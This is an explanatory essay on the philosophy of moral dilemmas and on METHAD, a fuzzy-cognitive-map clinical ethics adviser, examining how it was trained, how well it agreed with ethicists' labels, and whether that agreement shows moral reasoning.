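# Can an algorithm resolve an ethical dilemma? What proof-of-concept systems do and do not show

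## What is an ethical dilemma, and what counts as resolving one?

An ethical dilemma, in the everyday sense, is a situation in which someone has moral reasons to do each of two things but cannot do both. Doctors face such situations often enough that many hospitals have an ethics committee or a consultant to advise on them. Several research teams have built small computer programs that give similar advice, taking in a description of a case and producing a recommendation. The teams have called the results a proof of concept. The best known of these programs is METHAD, an adviser on clinical ethics that appeared in 2022. Bryan Pilkington and Charles Binkley replied to it in "Disproof of Concept". Judging between the two sides requires knowing what a dilemma is and what it would take to resolve one, and philosophers have long argued about both.

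Suppose a man of seventy is in hospital with an infected leg, and the infection has spread to his blood. The surgeon is confident that he will live if she amputates and die within days if she does not. He has refused the operation twice, in nearly the same words. But he has a high fever, he got the year wrong this morning, and when a nurse asked him what would happen without surgery, he said he would be home by the weekend. His daughter says that he has always dreaded depending on other people and that the refusal is just like him. The nurse thinks it is due to the fever. A patient who can understand and weigh a decision of this kind has what doctors call "capacity", and may ordinarily refuse even life-saving treatment. If he lacks capacity, doctors may ordinarily treat him in his own interests. Nobody on the ward is sure whether this man has it.

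### Conflicts and genuine dilemmas

The surgeon faces a moral conflict, meaning that she has moral reasons to do each of two things but cannot do both. Many such conflicts are easy to resolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* begins with an example from Plato, in which a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind and wants it back. People ought to return what they borrow, and they ought to protect others from harm, but here the second requirement plainly overrides the first. A genuine dilemma is a moral conflict in which neither requirement overrides the other, so any choice violates one of them.

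Philosophers disagree about whether ethical dilemmas exist. Jean-Paul Sartre gave one possible example, a student in occupied France torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who had no other comfort. A harder case comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration-camp guard tells a mother to choose which of her two children will die and says both will die if she refuses. Ranking moral rules by importance might settle the student's case, but it cannot settle Sophie's, because the same rule (save your child) supports both of her options.

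Psychologists use the term "moral dilemma" more loosely than philosophers do. In *Moral Dilemmas*, a survey of the psychological research, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane point out that experimenters tend to count any moral trade-off as a dilemma, including the choice between helping a child who has collapsed in the street and arriving on time for coffee with a friend. The survey reserves "genuine" for conflicts between weighty considerations, where it is fitting to feel torn even if one knows what to do, and uses "ultimate" for what philosophers call a genuine dilemma. So a program that handles "moral dilemmas" in the psychologists' sense may never have been given a case that a philosopher would call a moral dilemma.

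The case of the man with the infected leg is hard to classify. Philosophers distinguish conflicts in which one requirement prevails, though the agent cannot tell which, from conflicts in which neither prevails. Everyone agrees that the first kind exists. The surgeon's conflict looks largely like that kind, because she would usually have her answer if she were certain whether the man understood his situation. But understanding comes in degrees. He may grasp that he is refusing an operation but not that he is dying, and it is conceivable that no further fact about him would settle whether he understands enough. In that case, the conflict could remain however thoroughly she tested his understanding.

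### The argument against genuine dilemmas

Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that a good moral theory would leave no room for genuine dilemmas, and philosophers have seriously challenged this assumption only in the last sixty years or so. One reason for it is practical. People want guidance from a moral theory, and a theory that requires two incompatible acts gives them none. The other reason is logical. In the notation used here, O(A) means "the agent ought to do A", C(A) means "the agent can do A", and ¬ means "not". In this case, A is honouring the man's refusal and B is amputating to save his life.

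1. O(A).
2. O(B).
3. ¬C(A and B): the surgeon cannot do both.
4. If O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B): duties combine. Philosophers call this the agglomeration principle.
5. If O(X), then C(X), whatever act X is: "ought" implies "can".
6. O(A and B), from 1, 2 and 4.
7. ¬O(A and B), from 3 and 5.

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one earlier line must be rejected. Line 3 is a fact about the case. Opponents of dilemmas, including Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman, keep the two general principles and deny that lines 1 and 2 are ever both true once the agent has taken everything into account. Among those who believe in dilemmas, E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg rejected the principle that "ought" implies "can", while Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen rejected agglomeration.

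Williams's reason was that the principle misdescribes what people in a conflict think. Nobody in the surgeon's position believes that she ought to both amputate the leg and leave it alone. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) quotes Williams on such an agent: "What he thinks is that he ought to do each of them". "Can" works the same way, since the surgeon can do either thing but not both.

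Beirlaen agrees that agglomeration causes the problem but thinks that rejecting it entirely is too drastic. He borrows the case of Smith, a pacifist who, under his country's law, ought to fight or perform alternative service. Smith also ought not to fight. Anyone would conclude that he ought to perform the service, but that inference combines two duties, so it fails without agglomeration. Beirlaen therefore proposes that duties combine only when the agent can fulfil them together. This restriction blocks line 6 in the surgeon's case, but she can still conclude from a duty to explain the operation and a duty to relieve the man's pain that she ought to do both. A sceptic may find the rule ad hoc, though the Smith example gives it some independent support.

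A second argument also derives a contradiction, and it may be stronger. It assumes that no act is both obligatory and forbidden (O(A) → ¬O(¬A)), and that if one act unavoidably involves another, a duty to do the first implies a duty to do the second. Amputating unavoidably involves overriding the refusal, so if the surgeon ought to amputate, she ought not to honour the refusal, O(¬A). But by line 1 she ought to honour it, which contradicts the first assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these assumptions are more plausibly true by definition than agglomeration and "ought implies can", and Williams's influence may partly explain why the other argument is more common in the literature. People who believe in dilemmas commonly respond by rejecting the second assumption.

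Examples will not settle whether genuine dilemmas exist, because a person may be unable to say which of two duties prevails although one does. Even in Sophie's case, opponents can reply that she has a single duty, to save one child or the other, just as a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning people does no wrong by saving only one. Believers in genuine dilemmas find this reply much less convincing when every option is morally forbidden.

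A program designed to give exactly one recommendation will give the surgeon one whether or not her conflict has a single answer. The recommendation is therefore no evidence that it does.

### What happens to the duty that loses

The best-known account of how duties can conflict without contradiction is Ross's theory of prima facie duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930). An act is a prima facie duty if it has a feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it the agent's actual duty if it had no other morally significant features. Ross apologised for the Latin because it suggests a first impression that may prove false. He meant something as real as gravity, which pulls a body one way even though the body's path depends on all the forces acting on it.

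Ross's list of duties, which he did not claim was complete, consists of fidelity (keeping promises and telling the truth), reparation for wrongs one has done, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement, and non-maleficence (not injuring others). He thought non-maleficence was more binding than beneficence when the two conflict, but he offered no general ranking or formula. In his view, an agent with conflicting duties must study the situation until she forms the considered opinion "(it is never more)" that one of them is more pressing. Ross held that the general principles are self-evident, as axioms are, but that judgements about particular cases are neither self-evident nor deducible from the principles. He compared them to the judgement that a poem is beautiful, which no one reaches by adding up the merits and defects of its parts.

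Ross thought that a duty still matters when another duty outweighs it. A man who breaks a promise in order to relieve someone's distress has acted rightly and has no cause for shame, but he will feel compunction, and he has a further duty to make it up somehow to the person he let down. What is still owed or regretted after a justified choice is usually called a moral remainder. If the surgeon rightly amputates, she may still owe the man an explanation when the fever has gone, and perhaps an apology.

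Williams made the remainder central to the subject. In his 1965 essay *Ethical consistency*, he complained that philosophers had come to treat emotions as incidental to morality, even though whether we admire a person depends a good deal on what he feels. He compared conflicts of duty with conflicts of belief. Someone who discovers that two of his beliefs cannot both be true drops one and has nothing to regret. But when two duties conflict, Williams thought, the one the agent does not act on still matters. Bina (2024), in *Moral Conflict Resolution and Normative Adjustment*, interprets him as saying that we would be wrong to praise a person who claimed to have "solved" such a conflict and felt no remorse.

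Some philosophers use this to argue that genuine dilemmas exist. Whatever Sartre's student does, they say, he will feel guilty and ought to. Since guilt is fitting only when one has done wrong, he does wrong either way. But an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will feel intense regret even though she has done nothing wrong. Insisting that the student should feel guilt, and not merely regret like the medic's, assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, raises a different objection to Williams: if a moral obligation is one reason among others and other reasons can defeat it, Williams still has to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Ross's promise-breaker suggests that remainders do not depend on genuine dilemmas. Philosophers who believe in genuine dilemmas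 and those who don't can therefore both accept that a person may choose rightly and still have something left to do.

Ruth Barcan Marcus (1980), who also believed in dilemmas, argued that a moral code can be consistent even if it sometimes tells a person to do two incompatible things. On her definition, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which everyone can obey all of them in all circumstances. "Save your patients' lives" and "honour your patients' refusals" are consistent, since there could be a world in which nobody ever refuses a treatment they need. Such rules conflict because of how things happen to be in this world. Greenspan (1983), discussing the paper, gives the example of a doctor with two patients in equal need, who ought to save each and cannot save both. She takes Marcus to mean that the doctor's problem is more than uncertainty about which patient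 to choose.

Under Marcus's definition the code is not incoherent, but that is little help to the doctor, and it would be little help to a programmer. Software could find a set of moral rules consistent in Marcus's sense and still derive two incompatible instructions from them about the man with the infected leg.

### Principlism

*Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published in 1979, sets out an approach to medical ethics that descends from Ross's list and is now usually called principlism. Principlism has four principles: respect for autonomy (people's right to decide about their own lives), beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. The last three are also on Ross's list, though by justice he meant matching happiness to merit, and the medical principle is mostly about sharing out care fairly. In the surgeon's case, autonomy is the main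 reason not to operate, while beneficence favours the amputation. Non-maleficence gives reasons on both sides, since cutting off a man's leg against his will is an injury and letting him die of a treatable infection may be another. Justice has little bearing on the case unless somebody else needs the operating theatre.

No principle on the list automatically beats the others, so a doctor whose principles conflict needs some way to go on. One way is balancing, which means judging which principle weighs more in the case at hand. The surgeon might decide that so muddled a refusal counts for little against a life. Balancing stays close to the particulars, but it inherits the obscurity of Ross's "considered opinion". Bina complains that Ross never makes clear what kind of reflection is supposed to produce the answer, and that the choice seems to fall back on individual intuition. (Whether numbers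 could do the weighing better is a separate dispute.)

The other way is specification, making a principle more precise so that it no longer conflicts with another in a given kind of case. "Respect refusals" might become "respect the refusal of a patient who understands what will happen without the treatment". The man said he would be home by the weekend, so the narrower principle does not cover him, and the surgeon may operate without breaching it. Alan Donagan made a similar claim about moral rules in general, that they hold absolutely because any apparent exception is a condition tacitly built into the rule.

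But the surgeon could just as well narrow the other principle. "Save life" might become "save life unless the patient has refused consistently", and this man has. That version also removes the conflict, but it leads to the opposite verdict (the act recommended, apart from the reasons for it). She needs a reason to prefer one version to the other, and in looking for one she may end up balancing the two principles after all.

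### Four senses of "resolve"

When someone claims that a person or a program has resolved the surgeon's conflict, the claim could be any of the following:

- that it gave a verdict;
- that it gave the right verdict;
- that it justified the verdict by reasons;
- that it settled the matter among the people involved.

A program that printed "operate" no matter what anyone typed would give a verdict on the man with the infected leg. If he lacks capacity and amputating is right, that verdict would be correct, but the program would have printed the same word about a patient who had understood everything and thought it over for months. It would offer no reasons, and the daughter would learn nothing from the printout about whether her father meant what he said. A program can therefore give a verdict without providing anything else on the list, and can be correct in one case without responding to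 the facts that make its verdict correct.

Each of the other items can also occur without the rest. The surgeon could examine the man carefully, reason well, operate, and still be wrong, because the man had understood more than he showed. Ross saw much truth in calling the right act a fortunate act, since the agent always takes a moral risk. Agreement does not guarantee the right decision either. The daughter may give in because she is exhausted or because she defers to the surgeon's authority.

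If the case is a genuine dilemma, every verdict breaches some moral requirement, and any claim to have found one that doesn't would be false. A person or program could still give a defensible verdict and acknowledge the breach.

For some writers, whether a moral conflict has been resolved depends partly on the people involved. Bina suggests that solving one may mean solving it for oneself and for the others it affects, by exchanging reasons with them, and he contrasts this with the "cold" application of an impersonal code. The Embassy of Good Science's *Moral conflict and moral dilemma*, a guide for researchers, describes some conflicts as resolved to the full satisfaction of the parties, with nothing left to regret. In one of its examples, a colleague has helped too little to earn authorship of a paper. The guidelines rule out naming him as an author, but the authors can thank him in the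 acknowledgements. Where no such solution exists, the guide recommends moral case deliberation, in which a facilitator leads a group through the values at stake. Participants are supposed to come away aware of what their choice will damage and ready to take responsibility for it.

The acknowledgements are a reminder that people often deal with a conflict by finding an option that was not among the original choices. On the ward, somebody might suggest giving antibiotics for twelve hours, if the infection allows it and the man agrees, and asking him again when his temperature has dropped. A program that can only choose between "operate" and "do not operate" cannot suggest this.

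### What a proof of concept proves

A proof of concept is a small demonstration meant to show that a method can in principle do a stated task. If engineers want to show that a drone can carry blood from one hospital to another, one successful flight is enough. That flight provides almost no evidence about how often drones crash, but it does show that delivery is possible, because everyone agrees beforehand on what a delivery is and can check whether the blood arrived.

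That agreement is missing for moral conflicts, so the value of a demonstration depends on which task its makers say the system can do. If the task is to give a verdict, the program that always prints "operate" is already a proof of concept, and so is a coin toss. To show that a method gives right verdicts, its makers need an independent way of knowing which verdicts are right, but Ross thought that even a careful judge has only an opinion. To show that a program can justify its verdict, they would have to produce reasons and show that the verdict depended on them. To show that it can settle a disagreement, they would have to test it with the people involved, such as a surgeon, a nurse, a daughter and, if he is well enough, the patient.

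## How does METHAD reach its recommendations, and how well did it do?

Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) designed METHAD, short for Medical Ethics Advisor, to reproduce as closely as possible what ethics committees usually recommend about a treatment (*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*). They tested it on textbook cases, not on patients. They knew of only one earlier program of this kind, by Anderson, Anderson and Armen, which covered far fewer types of case.

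Meier and colleagues chose principlism because the same few principles apply to every case and a programmer can break them down into numbers. They do not argue that it is the correct moral theory.

### What the user enters

A doctor using METHAD fills in a form with up to twenty entries, alone or with the patient. The surgeon treating the man with the infected leg would first enter his current state of health. She would then enter how much the operation could lengthen his life or improve its quality, how likely each gain is, and what would probably happen to him without the operation. A slider records whether he would rather have a longer life or a better one. She would also enter how much the amputation might shorten his life or make it worse, how likely that is, and how willing he is to take the risk.

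Quality of life is a difficult input to score because people who have never lived with a disability tend to underestimate how good life with it can be, and each standard questionnaire suits some illnesses better than others. The team therefore let the user choose the questionnaire and enter the score.

The other entries concern autonomy. METHAD offers four answers for capacity: not capable, marginally capable, moderately capable and fully capable. Doctors usually treat capacity as all or nothing, and Meier and colleagues call the two middle answers experimental. The surgeon also enters whether the man is an adult, what he wants, and whether he has left written instructions (an advance directive) that fit the present decision. If the daughter speaks for him, the surgeon enters how well she knows his wishes.

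Doctors in most countries take these sources in a fixed order. A capable patient's choice comes first, then a valid directive, then the word of a surrogate such as the daughter. If nobody knows what the patient would want, they do what is medically best for him. Meier and colleagues expected METHAD to learn much of this order from examples, by giving a patient's wishes more weight the more capable he is, and did not describe it as a fixed rule.

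Meier and colleagues left justice, the fourth principle, off the form because there is no agreed theory of what a fair share of medical care is. Britain's National Health Service tries to get the most benefit from its budget, while American health care has traditionally left people to look after their own health. To include justice, the researchers would have had to choose between such approaches. METHAD therefore bases its recommendations only on the individual patient, and users must decide for themselves whether a treatment costs too much.

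### From the form to a number

METHAD turns the entries into a recommendation using a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network of named factors joined by weighted links. Such maps are also used outside ethics. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2021), which covers methods of training them, cites work on ecology and on the success of IT projects.

Each factor in the map is a node with a value between 0 and 1. METHAD has 21 nodes and 54 links. Some nodes stand for facts about the patient, others for principles, and one for the recommendation. The twenty entries cannot each have their own node, because together with three principles and a recommendation they would need at least 24. A rise in one node tends to raise another if the link is positive, as capacity raises autonomy, and to lower it if the link is negative, as a loss in quality of life lowers non-maleficence.

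The program updates the nodes step by step. To update a node, it multiplies the value of every node that feeds into it by the weight of the connecting link, adds up the products, and puts the sum through an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. In symbols:

xⱼ(t + 1) = f( Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ(t) )

Here xᵢ(t) is the value of node i at step t, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link from node i to node j, and f is the S-shaped function. The program repeats this calculation until the values stop changing. The final value of the recommendation node is METHAD's answer, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly for it). In testing, the team counted 0.5 or more as approval.

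A much smaller map shows how this works. Its structure, weights and S-shaped function are all invented. It takes for granted that the patient has refused an operation, and it has two inputs, the medical benefit of operating and the patient's capacity. The links are:

- benefit to beneficence, +1
- beneficence to recommendation, +1
- capacity to autonomy, +1
- autonomy to "follow the refusal", +1
- "follow the refusal" to recommendation, −0.8

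The S-shaped function is f(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−6(z − 0.5))). It turns a sum of 0 into 0.05, leaves 0.5 as it is, and turns 1 into 0.95. If the benefit is as large as possible and the patient is fully capable, both inputs stay at 1. The other nodes start at 0.

| Step | Beneficence | Autonomy | Follow the refusal | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
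| 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

At step 2, the recommendation is f(0.95 − 0.8 × 0.05), or 0.92. At step 3, it is f(0.95 − 0.8 × 0.94), or 0.14. The values don't change after step 3, so the map's final recommendation is against operating.

The recommendation in the small map rises sharply before it falls, and one of METHAD's published examples behaves similarly. In that example, a capable patient refuses a treatment that would save his life. Meier and colleagues describe an "initial spike" as the program calculates the medical benefit, and then a fall as it takes account of his capacity. In the small map, the spike appears only because the path from capacity to the recommendation is one link longer than the path from benefit. Adding a node to the benefit path would remove the spike and barely change the final answer. METHAD's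 spike may well have the same cause, so its resemblance to a person having second thoughts is not good evidence that the program is deliberating.

If the patient is not capable at all (an input of 0), the small map settles at 0.92 and recommends operating. It settles at 0.85 for "marginally capable" (1/3) and 0.25 for "moderately capable" (2/3). Either description could plausibly fit the man with the infected leg, so whether the map recommends operating would depend on which of two neighbouring boxes the surgeon chose on the form.

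### Where the weights come from

The recommendation depends just as heavily on the weights of the links. If the last link in the small map were −0.3 instead of −0.8, the map would settle at 0.74 for a fully capable patient and recommend operating against his will. The team's ethicists advised on which factors to include and which to link, but a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution, set the weights.

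The algorithm starts with a pool of random guesses, each a complete set of weights. It runs the training cases through the map with each guess and measures how close the outputs come to the labels, the answers attached to the cases. It then breeds a new generation from the best guesses, occasionally changing some weights at random to keep the pool varied. It stops when the results are good enough or have not improved for a set number of generations. If the label for the capable patient who refuses is 0, a guess with −0.8 on the last link misses by 0.14 and a guess with −0.3 misses by 0.74, so guesses like the first will tend to contribute more to later generations.

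IEAI's *METHAD* (2024), from the Munich institute that funded the project, lists several other methods the team considered, including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Meier and colleagues describe their choice, a fuzzy cognitive map, as a compromise. A deep neural network would have needed far more cases, and nobody could have said what its internal nodes stood for. Explicit rules are easy to read, but they treat each factor as either true or false, and the team thought that covering every combination would take a very long and convoluted list. In a fuzzy cognitive map, factors can have degrees, and an ethicist can look up how strongly the trained map links capacity to autonomy.

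### The cases and their labels

To train the map, the team needed cases with answers. It took 69 cases of the kind that come before ethics committees, drawing them from seven published collections instead of its own hospital to reduce the influence of local habits. It decided against court judgments because courts consider matters that have no bearing on medical ethics, and what is legal is not always ethical. It also decided against surveys of the public, which could not convey the detail of a clinical case.

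The collections often suggested a preferred answer, which became the label. Where they did not, the team's ethicists supplied the decision they thought ethics committees would most likely reach. Meier and colleagues do not report how many labels were predicted this way, and they state that even committees' real decisions are not morally objective. If the same ethicists advised on the map and supplied missing labels, the map may agree with the labels partly because both reflect one group's view of medical ethics.

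The cases may not have been very hard. IEAI describes the project's test cases as situations with a "common understanding about the permissible resolutions". Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, describe the decisions in the training data as "rather obvious". Starting with such cases makes some sense, because a case on which ethicists split evenly has no obvious label. But we can learn little from METHAD's score about conflicts in which neither side prevails.

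Sixty-nine cases are very few for this kind of training, so the team added copies of the original cases, each with one value changed. Suppose one case concerns an adult who refuses dialysis, and the copy differs only in that he lacks the capacity to decide. If the label changes too, the pair is clear evidence that capacity matters here; if not, capacity matters less, at least in this combination of circumstances. Someone has to label every copy, so the copies add more of the labellers' judgement but no new patients.

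### How often METHAD agreed with the labels

A program can do well on the cases it trained on simply by fitting their peculiarities, so a fair test needs cases held out of training. Meier and colleagues had too few cases to set any aside permanently, so they used three-fold cross-validation. They divided the cases into thirds, trained on two of them (46 cases) and tested on the remaining 23, then repeated this until each third had served as the test set. They kept the mix of case types the same in each third. Because a genetic algorithm involves chance, they trained ten models for each train-test split and averaged the results.

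METHAD agreed with the labels in 92% of training cases and 75% of held-out cases. On average, its output differed from the label by 0.11 in training and 0.23 in the test. A case can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. For example, an output of 0.45 is close to a label of 0.6 but counts as a disagreement, while an output of 0.55 counts as agreement with a label of 1, even though the output is nearly neutral and the ethicists are certain.

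The results varied a good deal between types of case:

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement on held-out cases | Average difference on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% | 0.18 |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% | 0.17 |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% | 0.22 |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% | 0.23 |
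| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% | 0.25 |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% | 0.32 |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% | 0.30 |
| All | 69 | 92% | 75% | 0.23 |

METHAD did worst on mental health, where it agreed with the labels 27% of the time, which is worse than chance. But there were only three such cases. With one in each test set and ten models per division, 27% is about eight right answers out of thirty, and all thirty concern the same three patients. That shows little about psychiatry, except that the program had almost nothing to learn from. The result for futile treatment is more worrying, because there were nine cases and METHAD still agreed with the labels only 60% of the time.

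The project's web page, *METHAD* by Meier, Hein and colleagues, shows the program's recommendations in three example cases. In the first, the parents of a ten-year-old with leukaemia want to stop chemotherapy because of its side effects, although it is working and the outlook is good. METHAD recommends continuing, as the ethicists did. In the second, a woman with limited capacity asks for a treatment that is unlikely to prolong her life and will probably make it worse, and METHAD advises against it. In the third, a capable patient refuses a life-saving treatment, and METHAD recommends respecting the refusal. Early versions often handled such refusals badly.

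### Patients who refuse

The standard textbook case is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons, understanding that she may die. Most ethicists think doctors must respect her refusal. METHAD's outputs in such cases were consistently between 0.3 and 0.6 higher than the labels, so it leaned towards treating capable patients against their will. Some of these outputs would not have counted as errors in the agreement score. If the label is 0, an output of 0.4 is far too high, but it counts as correct because it is below 0.5.

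*Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) traces the error to the training cases. Patients usually want treatments that promise great benefit at little risk, so autonomy and medical benefit favoured the same answer in most of these cases. A map could therefore match the labels without giving much weight to autonomy when the two conflicted, and there were too few cases of capable patients refusing treatment to correct this. Meier and colleagues say they reduced the error by adding altered cases in which autonomy decided the matter.

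Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, suspect that METHAD's design favours intervention, partly because the scale has no neutral midpoint: an output of exactly 0.5 counts as approval. This cannot have mattered much, because an output with several decimal places will rarely be exactly 0.5. They also object that METHAD counts outcomes twice, once as benefits and once as harms. This does not obviously favour treatment, because harms are reasons against it, but it could still have outweighed autonomy, since two of METHAD's three principles concern how well the patient will do. Meier and colleagues do not report how many errors went in each direction overall, so their figures cannot show whether METHAD generally favoured treatment.

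A programmer could have prevented this error with one rule to follow the wishes of any patient who is an adult and fully capable. Meier and colleagues give almost exactly this rule as an example of the explicit approach they decided against. METHAD had to learn it from examples instead, and at first it learned something else. Adding cases fixed the problem, which the team already knew how to recognise. If METHAD had learned a similar mistake about a less familiar kind of patient, the team might not have noticed.

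### How reliable is the 75%?

METHAD's 75% agreement rate is uncertain because it comes from only 69 cases, with agreement in about 52. Treating each case as an independent trial gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 64% to 84%. That range applies to similar casebook cases and doesn't measure performance in a hospital. Editors choose cases for a casebook because they are instructive, so these cases may be quite different from those on a ward.

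The map also has 54 weights, but each training set has only 46 original cases. The genetic algorithm can therefore match some of the labels by luck, and the fall from 92% to 75% suggests that it did. Meier and colleagues are right that such a gap is to be expected with a small dataset, but it is still a reason to ignore the 92%.

Whether 75% is a good score depends on how well a much simpler program would do. A program that always prints "treat" would score 65% if 45 of the 69 labels favoured treatment, and would match METHAD if 52 did. Meier and colleagues do not report how many labels went each way, nor do they compare METHAD with a program that always gives the more common answer. METHAD is not that crude, since it recommends treating the child with leukaemia and not treating the patient who refuses. A better comparison would be with a short rule, such as "follow the wishes of capable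 adults, and otherwise do what is medically best". If that rule also scored 75%, the map and its 54 weights would not have improved the verdicts.

The altered copies may also have made the test too easy. Suppose the case of a Jehovah's Witness is in the test set, and a copy that differs only in her expected quality of life is in the training set. METHAD would then have trained on nearly the same question with, in all likelihood, the same answer. To avoid this, the team would have had to divide the original cases first and copy only those in the training set. Meier and colleagues say that they tested the model on data not used in training, but they do not say whether they kept copies of the test cases out of the training set. The 17-point drop is mildly reassuring, since a test set full of near-duplicates should have produced a smaller one.

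A similar worry applies to the 92% agreement on held-out refusals. The team noticed the error with capable refusers while looking at test results, and added training cases to correct it. Meier and colleagues do not make clear whether they ran the cross-validation afterwards. If they did, they had already seen some of the test cases when they adjusted the training data, and a fresh set of refusals would be a better test.

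Some of these questions have simple factual answers that the journal article does not give. Readers can look for them in the technical follow-up, *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (Hein, Meier and colleagues, 2022), which describes the method for engineers. Meier refers readers to it for a detailed evaluation. In the abstract, Hein and colleagues say that the model approximates the ethicists' answers "fairly well", but they give no number.

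### What the team claims

Meier and colleagues say the small dataset served mainly to test whether the program is "in principle, able to generate reasonable recommendations" by a process learned from examples. They call the results promising and say that making the recommendations more robust would take hundreds of new cases.

Elsewhere they claim more, concluding that they have proposed a way for machines to "solve a range of real-life moral dilemmas" in medicine and that the basic technology for aiding ethical decisions now exists. Meier and Hein (2023), in *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, call METHAD the "world's first algorithm" for advising on a range of such dilemmas in health care. It may be the first, since the earlier program covered so few types of case. The claim that it can solve dilemmas is much harder to support with a test of agreement on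 69 textbook cases, especially if solving a dilemma requires more than a verdict.

The team acknowledges that METHAD has several limits. The program can advise only on whether to give, continue or stop a treatment, which leaves out many of the questions people bring to clinical ethicists. It can consider only facts that have a place on its form. If the form had no entry for loss of quality of life, for example, METHAD might recommend a treatment that extended a patient's life by a year of excruciating pain. The program is also unsuitable for cases in which users think principlism is the wrong approach. Although the team chose a method whose workings people can inspect, it concedes that the process will be harder to follow than a good discussion among ethicists.

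Meier and colleagues suggest using METHAD to train medical students and ethicists, or to give patients and families informal guidance on cases too minor for a committee. They don't propose letting it make decisions on its own in the foreseeable future, but they think programs might one day replace human judgement in some settings, such as an emergency that requires more decisions than people have time to make. Writing in 2026, Meier still considered 75% agreement a good result for a pilot study, but said that clinical use would require a much higher rate and that real decisions were best left to humans for now.

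## Does agreeing with ethicists show an ability to reason about moral conflict?

METHAD agreed with its labels in about three-quarters of held-out cases. Even a perfect score would leave open whether it can resolve ethical dilemmas, because a program might match ethicists' answers without reasoning in anything like the way they do. The METHAD article was subtitled "A Proof of Concept", and Pilkington and Binkley (2022) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Disproof of Concept*. Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 44 publications in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* and cite this reply twice, each time alongside other papers, once for the worry that programs may confuse people with information based on wrong assumptions and once for the objection that developers have relied on wrong assumptions or too little data.

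The argument below is a reconstruction of one way to defend the title "Disproof of Concept", and Pilkington and Binkley may not accept every step.

1. A proof of concept must show that a method can do the task its makers name.
2. METHAD's makers name the task of resolving ethical dilemmas.
3. Resolving an ethical dilemma requires reasoning about the conflict.
4. Agreement with ethicists' labels does not show that a program reasons about the conflict.
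5. So METHAD's agreement with the labels does not prove the concept.

Reasoning about a moral conflict here means working out what each consideration requires in the particular case and why one should take priority, then basing the verdict on that reasoning.

The first premise follows from what a proof of concept is, since making a drone hover doesn't show that drones can deliver blood. Whether the second holds depends on what the team is claiming. If Meier and colleagues claim only that METHAD can produce reasonable recommendations after training on examples, they haven't claimed that it can reason, and 75% agreement is some evidence for their claim. If they claim that it can solve real-life moral dilemmas, the objection applies. Relias Media's newsletter article *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics* reports that the team wanted to know whether algorithms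 can solve bioethical problems and, if so, whether that would be desirable. It quotes Meier as saying that the goal was not a product that would "replace human decision-making". Meier is modest there about how hospitals should use METHAD, but doesn't withdraw any claim about what it can do.

The third premise is false if "resolve" means only "give a verdict", since a coin toss can do that, and its verdict may even be right. But Demaree-Cotton and colleagues set two goals for a good decision in clinical ethics. It should be the right one, and patients should get an explanation of it in terms of the values involved and how much each weighs. A correct verdict without reasons meets only the first goal.

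The argument also depends on agreement being the only evidence available. Meier and colleagues could answer that anyone can inspect METHAD, because every node has a name and ethicists can compare the trained weights with those they would have suggested. They describe this check as possible but report no results from it in their article, so for now the case for METHAD depends on its agreement with the labels.

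### What a matching answer can show

Ethicists agreed about many textbook cases long before anyone built a program to judge them. One is an unconscious adult who needs difficult emergency surgery and will very probably recover. Nearly everyone would operate. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues contrast this case with that of Charlie Gard, a British baby whose parents and doctors went to court over his treatment. The question was whether three months of painful intensive care were worth a tiny chance of an acceptable life. A program that looks for cancer in lung scans can rely on tumours looking much the same from one patient to the next. It is far less clear that the right trade-off between pain and benefit for the adult is also right for the baby, but a program trained on cases like the adult's would apply it to the baby anyway.

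Still, a case with an agreed answer can contain a real conflict. Textbooks agree that doctors should respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood even when her life is at stake, but someone first had to reason their way to that answer. Similarly, when schoolchildren prove theorems that mathematicians proved centuries ago, their proofs are good evidence that they can reason. But the teacher has to read the whole proof, because a child who wrote down only the last line might have remembered it.

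Another problem is that some of the labels record only what the team expected an ethics committee to decide. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues compare this with the training of lung-cancer programs, which uses early scans in which radiologists saw nothing but later tests revealed cancer. Those programs can therefore learn signs that radiologists miss. METHAD's training data contain nothing that could correct a committee, so at best the program will copy committees, including their mistakes.

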